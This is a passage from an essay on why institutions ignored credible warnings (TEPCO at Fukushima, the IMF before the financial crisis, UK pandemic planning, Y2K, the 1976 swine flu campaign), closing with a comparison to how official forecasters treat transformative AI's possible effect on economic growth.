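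The comparison is a little unfair to TEPCO's managers of 2008, because Tohoku Electric could choose a higher site before building anything. The Tokai Daini plant is a closer match, since it was already running when the local prefecture published a new tsunami estimate in 2007. Its owner responded by raising the wall around the pumps by about 1.2 metres.

### The IMF before the financial crisis

The IMF monitors the world economy to warn governments of trouble. In *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis*, Lamdany and Wagner (2011) reviewed its work from 2004 to 2007 for the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office and found that its main messages stayed reassuring almost until the financial crisis began. In April 2007, a few months before credit markets seized up, the IMF forecast that strong world growth would continue and said that risks had declined since September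 2006.

People inside the IMF had described much of the danger. The IMF's twice-yearly report on financial stability identified many of the risks that later materialised, but only in general terms and alongside an optimistic outlook. One member of the executive board called the staff's favourable assessment in spring 2005 "the calm before the storm". That August, the IMF's chief economist, Raghuram Rajan, warned a conference of central bankers that financial innovation could make a crisis worse, and that a loss of confidence could freeze lending between banks. The IMF put the speech on its website but did not follow it up.

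The explanation for this that Lamdany and Wagner heard most often was that staff had thought Rajan's scenario improbable because they saw financial markets as inherently stable. Some of the people they spoke to also thought that colleagues had resented him for taking the lead on financial issues.

The IMF had a system for spotting countries at risk of a crisis, but applied it only to emerging economies. Some senior staff and board members suggested adding rich countries in 2003 and 2004. Others later said that it would have been uncomfortable to tell those governments they were on the list. When staff finally applied a version of the system to rich countries in 2009, using data from 2006, it identified the US, the UK and Iceland as high-risk. This result is unsurprising, because staff had designed that version after the crisis.

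The IMF's handling of Iceland is the hardest case to excuse. Iceland's banks had grown from about 100% of GDP in 2003 to almost 1,000%, and in 2007 an IMF board member remarked that the country was essentially operating like a hedge fund. Yet that year's IMF staff report called Iceland's medium-term prospects "enviable", and the banks collapsed in 2008.

Lamdany and Wagner attribute these failures mainly to groupthink, deference to the authorities of rich countries, departments that didn't share information, and poor incentives. Several senior staff said that strongly disagreeing with the prevailing view could "ruin one's career", while nobody suffered for a conventional assessment that proved wrong. Their account resembles Scharfstein and Stein's explanation of why forecasters herd, though it comes from people describing their own workplace.

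In a published reply, IMF staff (2011) accepted that they had failed to warn about the crisis but called groupthink "as much a description as an explanation". They argued that staff had considered contrary views and wrongly judged the mainstream evidence to be stronger. They also pointed out that most financial experts outside the IMF, from many countries and backgrounds, had missed the crisis too. If people with different employers and incentives made the same mistake, the IMF's internal culture can't be the whole explanation, though it may still explain why the IMF took so little notice of the few who were right.

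### Which explanations hold up

#### Low salience

South Korea and Taiwan are good evidence that vivid experience matters. Both had suffered serious coronavirus outbreaks, and both could test, trace and quarantine people quickly in 2020. The UK had only one confirmed case of SARS and had no comparable system. But the two Asian governments had also learned from their outbreaks that these measures could stop a coronavirus, which many British planners didn't believe. We therefore can't tell from the comparison whether the vivid memory or the better information mattered more. BBC News' *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic* reports that Jeremy Hunt, health secretary from 2012 to 2018, thought the UK might have avoided its first lockdown if it had learned from abroad.

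British leaders had thought about a pandemic, but the risk seems to have been salient to them only during an exercise or a briefing, until something more urgent took their attention. Prime Minister Theresa May told a cabinet committee in February 2017 that pandemic influenza was the greatest risk the country faced, and the committee never met again. Hallett heard that officials had shifted staff and money between competing emergencies at least 32 times since 2009.

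#### Cost

Shortages of money and staff only partly explain the inaction, because these institutions also failed to take steps that needed little of either. Cost clearly influenced TEPCO, but the company could have made electrical rooms watertight or moved backup generators uphill for much less than the price of a seawall. British officials repeatedly told Hallett that they lacked staff, but the briefing paper on South Korea would have taken a civil servant a few weeks. The IMF could have followed up on its own chief economist's speech at almost no cost.

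#### Divided responsibility

Divided responsibility explains some of these failures to take inexpensive steps. Nobody was responsible for carrying out the actions from the MERS exercise. Britain planned for dangerous new infections and for pandemics in separate programmes, so neither team had to consider what would happen if a dangerous new infection became a pandemic. At the IMF, one set of economists wrote about global financial risks and another advised individual countries. Almost half of the country economists who answered a survey said they seldom or never used the financial stability report.

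Divided responsibility explains less at Fukushima. The same company owned the plant, commissioned the estimate and would have paid for the seawall. It divided the responsibility only later, when it sent the question to an engineering society.

#### Fear of causing alarm

In its own account, TEPCO gave fear of causing alarm as a central reason for its failure to act. IMF staff censored themselves when writing about the largest member countries. In April 2008 the IMF estimated that financial losses could reach $1 trillion, and senior officials in some rich countries called the estimate alarmist. By that summer IMF management was saying that the worst news was over, but Lehman Brothers failed in September.

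The British government had published a register of national risks since 2008, with pandemic influenza at the top. So fear of alarming the public probably had little to do with the unfinished work.

#### Real uncertainty

Japanese judges have disagreed about whether TEPCO's managers had enough evidence to act. A criminal court acquitted three former executives in 2019, partly because it doubted that the 2002 warning was reliable enough to justify stopping the plant, and higher courts upheld the acquittals. In 2022, a civil court took the warning more seriously and ordered four former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen. An appeal court overturned that order in 2025. Since judges disagreed even after years of studying the documents, the managers' doubts in 2008 may have been sincere.

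Uncertainty is a weaker excuse in the British case. Two of Hallett's expert witnesses, Jimmy Whitworth and Charlotte Hammer, said it would be unreasonable to expect full preparation for an epidemic of that size from an unknown pathogen. But Whitworth also said that a coronavirus pandemic had been a "reasonable bet" before 2020. Because no one knew which virus would come, it made sense to build laboratories and tracing teams that would help against many viruses rather than make a detailed plan for one.

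#### A neighbouring risk

In all three cases, people were working hard on a related risk. British planners prepared for influenza. The IMF repeatedly warned that trade imbalances could cause the dollar to collapse, but when the crisis came, investors bought dollars for safety. After the 2007 earthquake, TEPCO's engineers were making its plants more resistant to shaking. Each organisation could truthfully say that it was taking pandemics, financial instability or natural disasters seriously. To notice what was missing, a reader of its plans would have had to ask which pandemic, financial crisis or natural disaster they covered.

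### The warnings nobody investigates

Governments hold inquiries after disasters, so the cases above leave out every warning of a disaster that never happened. This makes past judgements look worse than they were, as news reports of surprising AI results also do. If 1,000 credible warnings each have a 3% chance of coming true, investigators will study about 30 disasters and not the other 970 warnings, most of which officials may have been right to set aside. The review of Bazerman and Watkins's book similarly criticises it for basing much of its case on just two examples, one of which is the failure of airline security before the attacks of 11 September 2001.

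One way round this problem is to use only the odds that people had at the time. British officials put the chance of a pandemic at 3% a year. Covid-19 is expected to cost the UK government more than £376 billion. If one pandemic in three were that expensive, and better preparation saved a tenth of the cost, then preparation would be worth

0.03 × ⅓ × 0.1 × £376 billion ≈ £0.4 billion a year,

before counting any lives. Nobody in 2016 knew the £376 billion, but they did have a scenario with 750,000 deaths. Finishing the work from Cygnus would have been a good investment even if no pandemic had ever come.

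The same test goes against TEPCO. The 2002 panel gave each stretch of the trench about a 6% chance of a major tsunami earthquake within 30 years. The Japanese government has put the cost of the accident at more than 20 trillion yen. Suppose managers gave the panel only a one-in-ten chance of being right. The expected loss over 30 years would still be

0.1 × 0.06 × 20 trillion = 120 billion yen,

which is more than most estimates of the cost of a wall. A wall might have failed, however. TEPCO later calculated that one designed for the 2008 estimate would not have kept out the 2011 tsunami, which was larger and came over a wider front. In 2022, Japan's Supreme Court relied on similar reasoning when it cleared the state of liability. Watertight rooms would have been a better bet, because they don't depend on predicting where the water will come from.

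Nobody can make this calculation for the IMF, because its staff never gave the crisis a probability. Lamdany and Wagner ask only whether the IMF identified the weaknesses that were building up, and don't criticise it for failing to predict the date or size of the crisis. They acknowledge that they had the benefit of hindsight.

### When people did act

Organisations sometimes spend heavily to guard against something that has never happened. Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so they could have treated 2000 as 1900. Programmers had known this for decades, but most managers ignored it until the mid-1990s. Governments and companies then spent several hundred billion dollars checking and repairing their systems. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. In one of the more serious failures, a hospital computer in northern England miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and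 gave more than 150 of them the wrong estimate of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

People still argue about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or wasted money, because the small number of problems is consistent with both. Countries such as Italy and Russia did much less and also had few problems, but they depended less on computers and benefited from fixes that software companies had made for everyone.

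The Year 2000 problem shows that an abstract risk can get attention without a previous disaster, but the circumstances were unusually favorable. Everyone knew the date. Engineers could set a computer's clock forward and see what broke, and every faulty system had an owner who could pay to fix it. From 1998, American regulators also expected listed companies to tell investors about their preparations, which made it awkward to do nothing.

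The US government's response to swine flu in 1976 went much worse. In February, soldiers at a base in New Jersey caught an influenza virus apparently related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died of it. President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country, and more than 40 million people received the vaccine that autumn, but no pandemic came. The vaccine caused about one extra case of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, for every 100,000 people vaccinated. Officials stopped the programme in December, and the head of the agency that had recommended it soon lost his job.

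Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the affair for the health secretary in 1978, criticised officials for deciding at the same time to make the vaccine and to use it. The government could have manufactured the doses, stored them, and waited to see whether the virus spread. That would have prepared it for a small chance of disaster at low cost, and spared healthy people a vaccine they didn't need.

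In 2009 another swine flu virus did cause a pandemic. That July, England's chief medical officer told the health service to plan for as many as 65,000 deaths in the UK. The official toll was 457. An independent review by Deirdre Hine called the British response "proportionate and effective", but she worried that people would read a reasonable worst case as a prediction. Hallett thinks the mild outcome gave the government a false sense of security. Some participants in Cygnus relied on their memories of 2009 instead of consulting the plans.

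False alarms cost money, and they also make the next warning less believable. IMF staff raised this second problem when advised to err more often on the side of warning about risks. They feared that economists would recite a list of dangers in every report and that governments would stop reading the list.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

CBO's treatment of AI partly resembles these cases, since the agency called AI potentially transformative in one report but gave it only a tenth of a percentage point in its forecast. The IMF likewise described financial dangers in one report and left them out of its headline forecasts. A related risk is that official forecasters who include AI can truthfully say they have taken it into account, even though they mostly study a useful office technology that spreads gradually.

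Pandemics, tsunamis and banking crises had precedents. British officials could count three pandemics in a century and estimate a 3% chance of another each year. Geologists could find sand left by the tsunami of 869. For a several-fold rise in economic growth, forecasters have little precedent besides the industrial revolution, and they disagree about whether AI resembles it. A budget office can therefore claim uncertainty more credibly than TEPCO could.

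Low salience is also a poor explanation for the AI forecasts. Projections have barely changed as AI has become one of the most discussed subjects in the world, but they should have changed if forecasters had not been thinking about it before. The Social Security actuaries discussed AI and then decided to keep their number. Forecasters might still be overlooking the possibility of very fast growth, which is harder to picture than AI itself.

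AI companies have products to sell, unlike the seismologists who warned about Fukushima, so a forecaster has good reason to discount the companies' predictions. That reason does not apply to academic economists who reach similar conclusions from growth models.

It is also less clear how a budget office would act on the warning, since it produces forecasts, whereas TEPCO could have waterproofed a room. The OBR's central forecasts before 2020 rightly left out a pandemic, which had about a 3% chance of happening each year. The Treasury's mistake was having no plan for the economy if one came. By the same reasoning, a 1.8% growth projection can be sensible even if transformative AI is a serious possibility. The stronger criticism is that no official body has worked out what would happen to taxes, pensions and debt if growth rose several-fold.

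Publishing a probability might not be enough to make an institution act on a risk. The UK government had estimated the likelihood and death toll of an influenza pandemic and put it at the top of its risk register, but still did not finish acting on most of the lessons from Exercise Cygnus.
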